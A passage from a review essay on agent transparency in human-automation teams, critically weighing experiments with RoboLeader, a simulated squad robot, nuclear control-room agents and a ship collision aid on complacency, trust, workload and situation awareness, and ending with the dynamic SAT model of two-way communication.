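| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Time pressure rating, from 0 to 100 | 55.5 | 61.8 | 45.8 |

People who saw only the reason accepted significantly less wrong advice than people in either of the other groups. The researchers did not directly compare the group that saw no reason with the group that saw the reason and its age. Those two groups differed by 0.6, which is less than the standard error of the difference, so the experiment gives no good evidence that showing the reason and its age was better than showing no reason.

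The total number of correct decisions is weaker evidence. It rose when the agent gave a reason, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = .053). It fell when the reason's age was added, but that decrease was not significant either. Two-thirds of the decisions concerned correct advice, which all three groups usually accepted, so a large change in how people handled wrong advice had only a modest effect on the total.

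RoboLeader's reason for a detour gave participants no new information, because the map already showed the hazard. It probably reminded them what to check. Suppose the map shows fog and the commander then reports that it has lifted, but RoboLeader still proposes a detour. Someone who sees only "change recommended" has to find the fog icon, recall the commander's message and connect the two. If the proposal mentions fog, the contradiction is easier to notice. The statements of uncertainty in the IMPACT experiments may have helped in a similar way.

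Participants who accepted wrong advice may sometimes have been sensible rather than complacent. Because the detour was at least as safe as the original route, they had little reason to think that taking it unnecessarily would do harm. This was true of all three groups, so it does not explain the differences between them.

The other results gave little sign that explanations added to workload. Overall NASA-TLX scores, pupil size, and the number and length of fixations did not differ significantly between groups. The groups found about the same number of targets, but people shown the reason clicked on fewer false ones than people shown no reason. The groups' answers to questions about why the convoy was on its current route did not differ significantly. People shown the reason and its age noticed more of their surroundings than people shown only the reason, and predictions about the route's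 safety tended to improve from one level to the next.

The group that saw only RoboLeader's reason handled wrong advice best but gave the lowest trust ratings. Its ratings were significantly lower than those of the group that saw the reason and its age, although RoboLeader was equally reliable in both groups. The reason-only group also rated RoboLeader as less usable than either of the other groups did. Stowers and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ratings and performance with the IMPACT displays.

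### When the map shows both routes

In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the detour. Participants usually had one item of information about the original route and two about the detour. RoboLeader gave longer reasons, which listed each hazard with a high, medium or low weight. One group also saw the age of each report.

This time the reasons made little difference. People accepted an average of 1.00 wrong proposals out of six when the agent gave no reasons, 0.90 when it gave reasons, and 1.50 when it also showed how old the reasons were. These differences were not significant. The three groups also made almost the same number of right decisions, averaging between 13.2 and 13.4 out of 18.

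Even without reasons, people accepted far less wrong advice than in the first experiment. They also rejected far more correct advice, so the drop in wrong acceptances does not show that more information about the environment eliminated complacency. The next table converts the average results into acceptance and rejection rates and uses these to estimate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). The estimates are rough because they come from group averages.

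| Experiment and message | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, no reason | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| First, reason | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| First, reason and age | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Second, no reason | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Second, reasons | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Second, reasons and age | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

When RoboLeader gave no reasons, sensitivity was almost the same in both experiments. Showing hazards on both routes made people less inclined to agree with RoboLeader but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. Wright and colleagues suspect that seeing two hazards on the detour gave people more reason to reject it. They therefore advise caution in comparing the experiments, especially because the messages also differed.

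In the first experiment, by contrast, the reason seems to have improved people's judgement and made them less inclined to agree. In the pooled results for the Recommender, a fuller display instead increased agreement. One possible explanation is that people had more room to improve with RoboLeader, since they rejected less than half of its wrong advice when it gave no reason. The Recommender's fuller display also marked one vehicle as better, while RoboLeader's message only named a hazard that people could check.

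The second experiment also provides only weak evidence that showing the age of the information is harmless. Adding the age raised wrong acceptances by 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 1.5, calculated from the published figures. The rise in the first experiment was about 1.5, so an effect of nearly the same size remains possible.

Other publications report the same pattern but probably add no independent evidence. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that performance fell and automation bias rose when RoboLeader gave more of its reasoning. Wright's doctoral dissertation (2016) describes two experiments with a three-vehicle convoy, which appear to be the same experiments as in the 2017 report. The evidence that a longer explanation can restore complacency therefore comes mainly from one comparison between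 two groups of 20 people.

### Differences between operators

Wright and colleagues also measured five traits: attitudes to automation, attention control, working memory, spatial visualisation (the ability to rotate objects in the mind), and spatial orientation (the ability to keep track of directions).

The questionnaire on attitudes to automation is meant to identify people with a high "complacency potential". In the first experiment, complacency potential was not significantly related to how often people rejected wrong advice, how much they trusted RoboLeader or how aware they were of the situation. In the second, people with low complacency potential rejected more wrong advice than people with high potential when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none.

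*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* interprets this to mean that reasons may harm people who are prone to complacency. The evidence for this is thin. The effect of reasons did not depend significantly on complacency potential, and only five people in the group that saw reasons, but not how old those reasons were, had low complacency potential scores. People with high scores also rejected more correct advice and rated RoboLeader lower for trust and usability. People who trust automation too much should do the opposite, so in this experiment the questionnaire may have identified people who were worse at the task in general.

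The other traits did not consistently predict good route decisions. In the first experiment, people with better spatial visualisation made more correct decisions, mainly in the group that saw only the reason. In the second, spatial visualisation made no significant difference. People with better spatial orientation made more correct decisions, and those with better attention control showed a similar trend (p = .051). People with more working memory accepted wrong advice less often in the second experiment, but this link appeared only when the researchers analysed exact scores, not when they divided people into high and low groups.

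With five traits and many outcomes, a few significant results would be likely by chance. Operators plausibly differ in how well they use explanations, but these results do not show which trait a designer should measure before deciding how much the agent should explain.

### Why a longer message might restore complacency

Wright and colleagues offer two main explanations for the return of complacency: too much information and ambiguous information. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) favours a form of the first, concluding that people who were given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the longest messages were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

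Overload does not easily explain the results of the first experiment. The longest message added only a time, and the simulation was paused while people read it. People who saw this message reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, and they noticed more of their surroundings. In the second experiment, people who saw the reasons and the age of each reason found fewer targets than those who saw only the reasons (40.3 compared with 47.7, p = .052). That fits overload better, but their overall workload ratings were no higher, and wrong acceptances did not rise significantly.

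People may still have been overloaded. They may have felt less pressure because they gave up checking and let RoboLeader decide. The researchers also averaged pupil size and fixations over whole missions, so a few seconds of difficulty after each proposal would hardly have affected these measures.

A more convincing explanation is that the added detail was ambiguous. Participants knew that the time showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but nobody told them how to use it. The messages gave ages such as one, four or six hours. If the commander has just reported that the fog has lifted, even a one-hour-old report is out of date. But someone could read "one hour" as recent and trust the report over the commander's message. Adding the age could therefore make it harder to notice the contradiction that the reason had made clear.

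The extra detail may also have given people a false sense of knowing enough. Including a time makes a message look precise and may suggest that someone has already checked it. The higher trust ratings and lower time pressure fit this explanation. But people completed the trust questionnaire after their missions, and those who had missed more of RoboLeader's mistakes had less reason to distrust it. People who were given no reason also missed many mistakes, and their trust ratings were fairly high without any detail to reassure them. Missed mistakes could therefore have caused the high trust, rather than the other way round.

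Decision times do not establish whether people were complacent either. Wright and colleagues generally treat a quick wrong acceptance as a sign of complacency and a slow one as a sign that the person struggled to combine the information. In the first experiment, however, the group given the reason alone made the fewest wrong acceptances and made them fastest, in 6.1 seconds on average compared with about 8 seconds in the other groups. A person can also think for a long time and then defer to the agent, or quickly make an honest mistake.

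The results are therefore evidence against simple overload in the first experiment, but they do not show whether ambiguity or false reassurance was the cause. The two are hard to distinguish because the longest message differed from the shorter one in both length and content. A better test would give one group a time with clear instructions for using it, and another group an equally long but irrelevant detail. If the instructions removed the problem, ambiguity would be the likely cause. If the irrelevant detail also increased wrong acceptances, the message's length or apparent precision would be a more likely cause.

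The researchers could also use the existing data to compare wrong acceptances for recent and old reports. If people accepted more wrong advice when the report was recent, they were probably using the report's time but misjudging what it meant. The eye-tracking data might also show whether people reread the commander's messages before accepting a detour.

Designers might remedy this by stating why a report's age matters. With a message such as "Fog reported four hours ago; the commander's update is newer", operators would not have to compare the times themselves. These experiments did not include such a message, so its effect on complacency remains to be tested.

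## Monitoring a robot that travels with soldiers

The Autonomous Squad Member is a small ground robot, simulated in the experiments, that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and makes its own way to a rally point. Participants could only watch it, whereas RoboLeader's operators could refuse a route. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the robot considers its surroundings, the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and what the soldiers are doing. From these it ranks competing priorities, such as saving time or conserving resources. It then chooses an action, such as going round an obstacle or taking cover, and predicts the time and resources the action will use.

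Soldiers on patrol have little time to study a screen, so the display shows the robot's plan, main priority and predicted losses in a few icons. According to Bhaskara, red blocks represent the losses. One block means a low predicted use of resources, two mean moderate and three mean severe. A solid block beside a faint one means that the robot predicts a low loss with certainty but that a moderate one is possible.

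Suppose the robot drives through a muddy ditch instead of going around it. The icons show that its priority is time, and one solid block and one faint one show that it predicts losing some battery charge. A soldier can see at a glance that the robot is not lost and warn the squad that it may arrive with less charge than planned.

### Status, reasons and projections

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested an early version of the display on 45 students in three groups of 15. The students answered questions while watching an icon of the robot follow a fixed path across a map in six scenarios.

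The first group saw only the robot's status, shown by four icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each icon was green, yellow or red. The second group also saw regions on the map where shelling, radio conditions or terrain could help or harm the robot. These regions explained why a resource had fallen. The third group also saw the expected state of each resource at the end of the route, and the regions on their map looked fainter where the information was uncertain.

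| Measure | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on which resources are green now | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Correct on which resources fell last | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Correct on why they fell | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before the task, from 11 to 77 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

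The groups differed most on the question of why resources fell, but this is poor evidence for the fuller displays because the first group's screen showed nothing about causes. The correct answer for that group was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered such questions unfair and left them out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A test of all four together was significant (p = .014), probably because different groups did well on different questions, but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two groups.

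Adding projections and uncertainty made almost no difference to the answers (p = .98 for the second group against the third). Projections had little chance to help, since none of the eight questions was clearly about what would happen next. The third group also seems to have made little use of the added information. When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the group's 15 members named the current status icons, but nobody named the projected icons or the uncertain regions. Only three named the coloured regions, which 11 people in the second group had found useful. People apparently fell back on the simplest part of the display when there was more to look at.

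The results for trust are also weak. Only the second group's ratings rose, by 3.5 points. The pattern of change across the groups was barely significant (p = .045), and no two groups differed significantly. Another trust questionnaire showed no such pattern. The third group started 6.9 points above the first and finished 7.4 points above it.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a two-page conference paper that appears to cover the same experiment, concluded that the display helped operators calibrate their trust appropriately. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment did not vary the robot's reliability and so could not test whether trust changed with it. In their longer report, the researchers say that the study, with only 15 people in each group, is better treated as a pilot. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*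 (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) also reported calibrated trust without excess workload, but found that more transparency did not improve situation awareness.

### Predictions help people understand the robot

A larger experiment gave clearer results. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 participants watch the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each participant used four displays:

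- Level 1 showed the robot's status, location, goal and surroundings, along with the strongest current influence on its reasoning.
- Levels 1 and 2 added the top priority behind its actions.
- Levels 1, 2 and 3 added its predictions, including its use of resources and its arrival time.
- The fullest display also showed uncertainty, for example with a wider, fainter field around a hazard whose exact position was in doubt.

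After the robot reacted to an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about the robot's status, its reasons and the outcome it predicted. Scores on status were similar across all four displays. People scored higher on the robot's reasons when the display included predictions than when it stopped at Level 2. They also forecast the robot's future state better with predictions than with either sparser display. Adding uncertainty information did not improve scores further. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) reported the same pattern a year earlier in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, probably from the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

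The icon meant to explain the robot's reasons did not significantly improve people's understanding of them, but the predictions did. The robot's top priority may have added little to what the Level 1 display already showed. A predicted loss shows what the robot is giving up for that priority, such as battery charge to save time. The improvement was modest, though, as the choice of display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores.

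The robot's own forecast was on the screen, so people's better forecasts show only that they noticed and remembered the red blocks. That is useful for a display designed for quick glances, but it doesn't show that people could have predicted the outcome themselves or noticed a bad prediction.

This experiment is difficult to compare with the first because the researchers had changed which information belonged to which level. Boyce and colleagues treated hazards on the map as Level 2 information, but the later display included the robot's view of its surroundings at Level 1.

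### What changes when the operator only watches

Participants in these experiments could not accept or reject the robot's decisions, so there were no hits or correct rejections from which to calculate sensitivity (d′) or response bias. The researchers also had no behaviour to compare with the trust ratings, so they could not tell how often a participant who rated the robot highly would have overruled it.

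Understanding the squad robot better also can't improve the outcome, because someone who realises that it has misjudged a hazard can only give a better answer at the next pause. With RoboLeader, a person who noticed that the fog had lifted could keep the convoy on its original route. The project's researchers planned to add controls, such as a way to change the robot's priorities. In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) later tested a simulated robot that also asked its human teammate for information.

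Understanding the robot better is unlikely to help people find threats directly, because the icons explain the robot's behaviour and don't show where threats are. The display could still have an indirect effect. People might spot more threats if it took less time to read, or fewer if extra detail kept their eyes off their surroundings. In the project's final study, how much of its reasoning the robot gave made no difference to how well people detected targets.

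Passive tasks may also hide differences between people. Boyce and colleagues found that spatial ability did not predict awareness of the robot, and they point to similar results from Oron-Gilad and colleagues' work with soldiers on foot. There, video game experience was related to performance on an active task but not on a passive one. Operators' skills may matter more when they have to act on the information.

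### Longer looks without higher workload ratings

Ratings of workload did not differ between the displays in any of these experiments, but eye tracking suggests that the extra information did take more effort to process. Selkowitz and colleagues found more cognitive processing with the fuller displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who count fixation duration as an objective measure of workload, note that fixations on the robot's displays lasted longer as transparency increased.

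A fixation is a moment when the eye stays still and takes in information, and it typically lasts 180 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*. If a soldier fixates on the display 20 times a minute and each fixation lasts 50 milliseconds longer (both invented figures), the soldier spends one more second of every minute looking at it. Few people would notice that when rating their effort on a questionnaire after a mission, but it could matter to a soldier who is supposed to be watching a tree line.

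Longer fixations do not always mean a higher workload. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, people under a heavier workload made more fixations but shorter ones, and their pupils widened. People who have too much to watch may have to look quickly from one thing to the next, while those with a dense but manageable display can stop to read it.

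Trust may also have affected how long participants looked. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* associates a high ratio of eye movement to fixation with under-trust, because doubtful users keep scanning, and a low ratio with over-trust or complacency. Participants trusted the squad robot most when the display included predictions, so some of the longer looks could in principle reflect trust instead of effort.

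Extra processing is still the most likely explanation, because people also gave better answers about the robot when the display included predictions. If they had stared at the icons only out of trust, they would have had no reason to understand the robot better. Fixation length alone can't show whether the processing was tiring or took attention from anything important. For that, researchers would need to measure how long people looked away from the scene and whether they missed threats during that time.

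### After the robot makes a mistake

In the project's final study, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied whether the robot was reliable and whether it gave surface or in-depth reasons. Every participant experienced all four combinations, watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training area while looking out for targets.

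In the final study, neither the depth of the robot's reasons nor its reliability affected target detection, workload or situation awareness. This is consistent with the earlier gain in comprehension, because that gain came from adding predictions, a new kind of information, while the final study added depth to reasons people already had.

The robot's errors lowered people's trust in it and had a lasting effect on how reliable they expected it to be. People also became less confident in their own assessments of its reliability. Giving in-depth reasons did not prevent these effects. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, a news release on the study, says that confidence fell after a mistake even when the robot was transparent about its reasoning.

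The study shows only that giving more reasons after an error did not help. Participants received reasons of some kind in every condition, so it does not show that explanations are useless after an error. The design may also have made the reliable and unreliable robots seem more alike than they were. If the effect of an error lasts, people who saw the unreliable robot first may have carried their doubts over to the reliable one.

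A lasting loss of trust can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is 90% sure that a robot is reliable, making a mistake at one obstacle in 100, and otherwise thinks it is unreliable, making a mistake at one in five. The unreliable robot is 20 times as likely to make a mistake at any given obstacle, so a single mistake should lower the observer's confidence that the robot is reliable from 90% to about 31%. The observer should now expect the robot to handle 86% of obstacles correctly, down from 97%. Returning to 90% confidence would take about 14 obstacles in a row without a mistake. At 31%, the observer is also less sure which kind of robot this is, which fits the participants' lower confidence in their own assessments.

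On this view, designers should aim to restore trust after an error only if the explanation shows that the error is unlikely to recur, for example because a branch briefly covered the camera. If the explanation shows that the robot mistakes tall grass for a wall, trust should stay low wherever there is tall grass. In-depth reasons that don't distinguish these cases give people little basis for trusting the robot again. A running count of the robot's recent successes and errors might help more.

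## How far the results hold across tasks, measures and operators

The value of a display may depend on whether operators can only watch the system, as with the squad robot, or choose between plans, as in IMPACT. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted experiments by what participants had to do. Their search of three databases returned 1,714 articles, and they kept 17 peer-reviewed studies of safety-critical work, the oldest from 2014.

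| Participant's job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an agent's proposals | 6 | Only one study measured it, and its two measures disagreed | No change found | Better decisions in three studies; response times varied |
| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged, higher in one study | Often better, but worse in one experiment |
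| Watching only | 6 | Better in some squad-robot work, otherwise little effect | Mixed | Rarely measured |

The evidence that transparency improves decisions is strongest for people who accept or reject a system's proposals. In three of the six studies of this task, they accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones with more transparency. However, two of the three are the IMPACT experiments, and the third used the Recommender. Later experiments with the Recommender found no overall gain in rejecting wrong advice. In another study, airline pilots spent less effort verifying an aid's suggestions for diverting aircraft. This saves time if the suggestions are sound, but less checking could also be a sign of complacency.

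Among the supervisory studies, the favourable results come mainly from a set of nuclear control-room experiments and two drone papers by one team. The drones showed changes to their flight paths or sent messages explaining which functions they could still handle. Operators' situation awareness improved and their workload fell. Only Guznov and colleagues found a higher workload, in a study where people put a robot back on its track. Most of the increase was on the physical demand scale of the NASA-TLX, possibly because participants counted the extra reading as physical effort.

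A tally like this gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of 176, and it can't show how large a benefit is. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted to compare the studies more rigorously, but some of the studies reported almost no statistics. Smaller reviews had reached similar but more cautious conclusions. In 2020, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed five studies and found emerging evidence that transparency makes people use automation more accurately, but adding more transparency did not consistently help. According to a summary of Bhaskara's 2017 review from Australia's DST Group, too much information could make performance worse.

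### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) provide the clearest example of a display that helped in one setting and failed in another. Their paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator.

The first two concerned automation that works on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe. An operator who doesn't see this automation working can be misled, and might, for example, blame a leak for a falling tank level when a controller has opened a valve. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved. Operators also had displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and received spoken and visual messages.

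According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. In the first experiment, messages identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and ratings of situation awareness did not change. In the second, operators rated their awareness higher when the spoken messages also gave the cause.

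In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting up the plant from cold, and the crew monitored it and intervened when necessary. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, any alerts, and its past and upcoming actions. Without these displays, operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The displays provided close to what the SAT model recommends, but they did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Operators with the displays detected fewer deviations and verified less of the information about the plant.

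Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention. An operator reading which step the agent has reached may miss a pressure trend that shows the step going wrong. But separate displays can't be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments also included some dedicated displays. The third experiment changed the displays, the kind of automation and the operator's role. To separate these causes, researchers could test the same agent with its reports either beside the plant readings or on separate displays.

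Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to agents. Their first two experiments are strong evidence that professionals benefit from seeing what local automation is doing. The experiments provide much less evidence about agents that run a whole process, the kind the SAT model is intended for.

### Two estimates of the average effect

In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis of transparency studies, which combined results statistically instead of counting them. It covered 81 studies by a later count. According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent's team found that transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate, improved their situation awareness and increased their dependence on the automation. Pharmer and colleagues describe the benefit to speed as medium and the effect on compliance as medium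 to large. They describe the benefit to accuracy inconsistently, as large in their introduction and small to medium in their discussion.

These labels usually refer to Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (Cohen's d is different from d′, which measures an operator's sensitivity.) With a small effect, the average person using the fuller display would do better than about 58% of people using the sparser one, and with a large effect, better than about 79%. The effect on accuracy is therefore quite uncertain. Greater dependence on the automation is an improvement only when the automation is right, and the pooled Australian experiments also found that people became more inclined to agree with it.

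Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but considered many of them too different to combine. One analysis pooled ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. The average effect could still be large enough to be useful, because ten studies with varied results are consistent with a wide range of averages.

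The two meta-analyses differ partly because Sargent and colleagues counted many things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm. A broad collection gives a more precise average, but that average may not describe any particular display. If, to use invented figures, the average effect were d = 0.3 and the true effects of different displays varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.4, nearly a quarter of new displays would make performance worse. A designer needs to know this spread as well as the average, which is why Rajabiyazdi also proposes calculating the likely range of effects in a new system.

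### Explaining a collision aid

Pharmer and colleagues tested two inexpensive kinds of transparency with students who steered a simulated ship away from another vessel. An aid called Caskade told them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The students had learned a rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship, although a left turn was sometimes better.

In an earlier study, Caskade's calculation did not include this rule, and people followed only 48% of its correct advice to turn left. The researchers then added the rule and told 72 new students about the change. These students followed 61% of the correct advice to turn left. People who know that an aid's calculation includes a rule have less reason to think that advice against the rule is a mistake.

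However, the researchers had changed both the aid and the instructions, and they compared the students with people from the older study instead of a new control group, so the explanation may account for only part of the effect. It is also unclear whether the students steered more safely. The discussion of this experiment reports an improvement, but the paper's general discussion reports that ships passed at about the same distance as before. The students also did not distinguish well between correct and wrong turn advice, since they followed 72% of the correct advice and 68% of the wrong advice.

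In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw a percentage showing Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. The table combines both groups and leaves out encounters where no turn was needed.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Correct recommendations | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 out of 9 | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 out of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 out of 12 | 64% |

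The percentages did not significantly change how often students followed correct or wrong advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. Students followed 61% of the wrong advice with the percentages and 51% without them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the percentages helped.

The percentages were not very informative. The displayed confidence was about ten points higher on easy encounters than on hard ones, while the share of correct advice was 42 points higher. Students in both groups also followed less of the advice on harder encounters, so they may have learned from experience how reliable it was, which the percentages were meant to show. The result is good evidence against adding a vague confidence score to a task with regular feedback. A score that separated nearly certain advice from advice that was right about half the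 time might work better.

### Experts and novices

Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review tested non-experts, usually students or local residents. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of experts in more realistic simulators have generally favoured transparency, with examples from nuclear control, driving and navigation at sea. The benefits are therefore unlikely to come only from testing students.

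Studies of students and studies of experts are hard to compare directly because students usually accept or reject isolated recommendations, while experts more often supervise a continuous process. A difference between their results could come from the task rather than from expertise. The best test would be to give experts and novices the same proposals on the same displays.

An expert sample is also most useful when the experiment resembles the expert's work. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators could use their knowledge of how ships behave. Pilots playing an unfamiliar desktop game can't draw on their experience to the same extent.

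That limitation applies to *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators performed four cockpit-like tasks at once. When a model estimated that their workload was too high, automation took over some of the tasks or suggested doing so. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimate and the thresholds for acting on it. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and harmed situation awareness, and they recommend hiding such information by default during demanding flight.

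The reported averages contradict much of the researchers' interpretation. Only two individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and system monitoring, differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the panel. On questions about what would happen next, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.63 with the panel and about 0.29 without it. Comprehension scores were better without the panel, but ratings on the NASA-TLX and SART did not differ significantly. The direction of the effect appears to be wrong in either the table or the interpretation, so the experiment is poor evidence for or against transparency until the researchers resolve the conflict.

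### Limits the experiments share

Small samples matter most when researchers find no difference. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium effect, so "transparency did not raise workload" is a weak claim when it comes from one such study. But only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found an increase in workload, and the pooled Australian experiments found a decrease. Transparency therefore doesn't have to increase workload, although a badly designed display still could.

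Conclusions about situation awareness are less secure because researchers measured it in four different ways. The nuclear crews' gain was measured with SART, a self-rating questionnaire, so the crews may have become more confident without becoming better informed. Their faster responses and better detection of deviations do not depend on that questionnaire. Some studies based on the SAT model found better awareness, but Skraaning and colleagues describe the effects as weak.

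Trust ratings are an equally poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed the aid. Patton and Wickens's meta-analysis of earlier studies found no significant correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. Researchers therefore have to count operators' decisions to find out whether a display prevents misuse.

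The experiments also added information in steps, and they assigned information to levels differently. Their results can still show that one complete display worked better than another, but they can't establish how much Level 3 helps in general, or that the SAT model's division into levels is the best one. Skraaning and colleagues also criticise the lack of a baseline with no transparency. If even the sparsest display explains something, the experiment measures only the value of extra explanation, not the value of having any.

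The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, show why that baseline matters. As Skraaning and colleagues recount, faulty sensor readings caused an automatic system to push each aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left the system out of the flight crew operations manual, and pilots in the cockpit had no way to tell what it was doing. The accidents had several causes, so we can't tell from them how much a better display would have helped. But the pilots lacked even the basic information that most participants in transparency experiments receive.

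Short training could bias the results in either direction. Pharmer and colleagues' sessions lasted about 45 minutes, including instructions. Brief studies can miss benefits that require practice, as one of the Australian experiments suggested. They could also overstate benefits, because people may read an agent's reasons carefully on their first day and ignore them after a year of sound advice. An experiment lasting an hour or two can't show which effect would be larger.

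Unpublished results are the main threat to estimates of the average benefit. If experiments that find no effect are less likely to appear in journals, a review of journals will exaggerate how well transparency works. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded technical reports and other work without peer review, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the risk of publication bias. Unpublished null results would lower the estimated average benefit, but they would not weaken the evidence that the plant-wide agent's extra screens and Caskade's confidence scores failed to help.

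## Communication in both directions

In most experiments so far, the agent reported to the operator, who could at most accept or reject its plans. That is not enough when the operator's priorities change during a mission. Suppose a planning agent has just sent Drone B to look for the missing boat when a relative phones to say that nobody aboard has a lifejacket. The operator now wants a faster search, but the planner is still using the old priorities. A fuller display of the planner's reasons would show the operator that the plan is out of date, but it would not update the planner.

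The planner also can't tell whether the operator already knows about the fog, in which case explaining it wastes time, or is too busy talking to the lifeboat crew to read anything. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* makes a similar point about RoboLeader. How much of its reasoning the agent should explain seemed to depend on what operators knew about the routes. That knowledge can change during a mission, so the agent would have to learn it from them.

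### The dynamic SAT model

The 2018 article therefore proposes a dynamic version of the SAT model. It keeps the three levels (now called goals and actions, reasoning, and projections) and adds loops between them. In the feed-forward loop, the agent's choice of plan determines which constraints matter and what outcomes it should expect, and a change in its reasoning changes its forecast. In the feedback loop, the agent compares its forecasts with what happens and revises its reasoning or its goal.

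The article's example is a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. It chooses the tree first, meets an obstruction on the way and changes its forecast. It uses what it has learned to plan a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction. It then gets stuck in mud, which it did not predict, so its new goal is to get out.

The human operator has what the article calls a "privileged loop" into this process, and can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a forecast at any time. In return, the operator must make their own intent, constraints and objectives clear to the agent. Each party reports on its own work and its part in the shared task, and the agent also shows how it understands the operator's task. The table applies this to the planner, with invented details.

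| Level | The planner's own work | Its understanding of the operator | The shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone B is flying to the search area | The operator is preparing a lifeboat | The planner finds the boat and the operator sends help |
| 2 | Drone B has the thermal camera that the fog requires | The operator is waiting for a position before launching | The lifeboat crew can't search efficiently in fog |
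| 3 | Drone B will arrive in 11 minutes | The operator will launch within 15 minutes, even without a position | An early sighting would shorten the lifeboat's trip |

The operator and the autonomous system don't need to know all the same things. Lakhmani cites research on human teams whose members work well with different knowledge, as long as it leads them to expect the same events. The operator doesn't need to know the drone's engine settings, but both need to expect a launch within 15 minutes.

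The dynamic model is meant mainly for agents that can learn from human input, or at least understand it. For IMPACT, the 2018 article suggests adding a chat box, which would require either extensive training for operators or an agent that understands ordinary language well. Language models have made such agents practical, but an agent that understands the words of a message can still misjudge what the operator wants.

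### Checking what the agent has understood

Operators can catch such mistakes if the agent shows what it believes about the operator. Lyons calls this robot-of-human transparency, and calls a robot's explanation of itself robot-to-human transparency. Robot-of-human transparency includes Lyons's teamwork and human state models. The dynamic SAT model adds the agent's view of the operator's goals, reasons and expectations.

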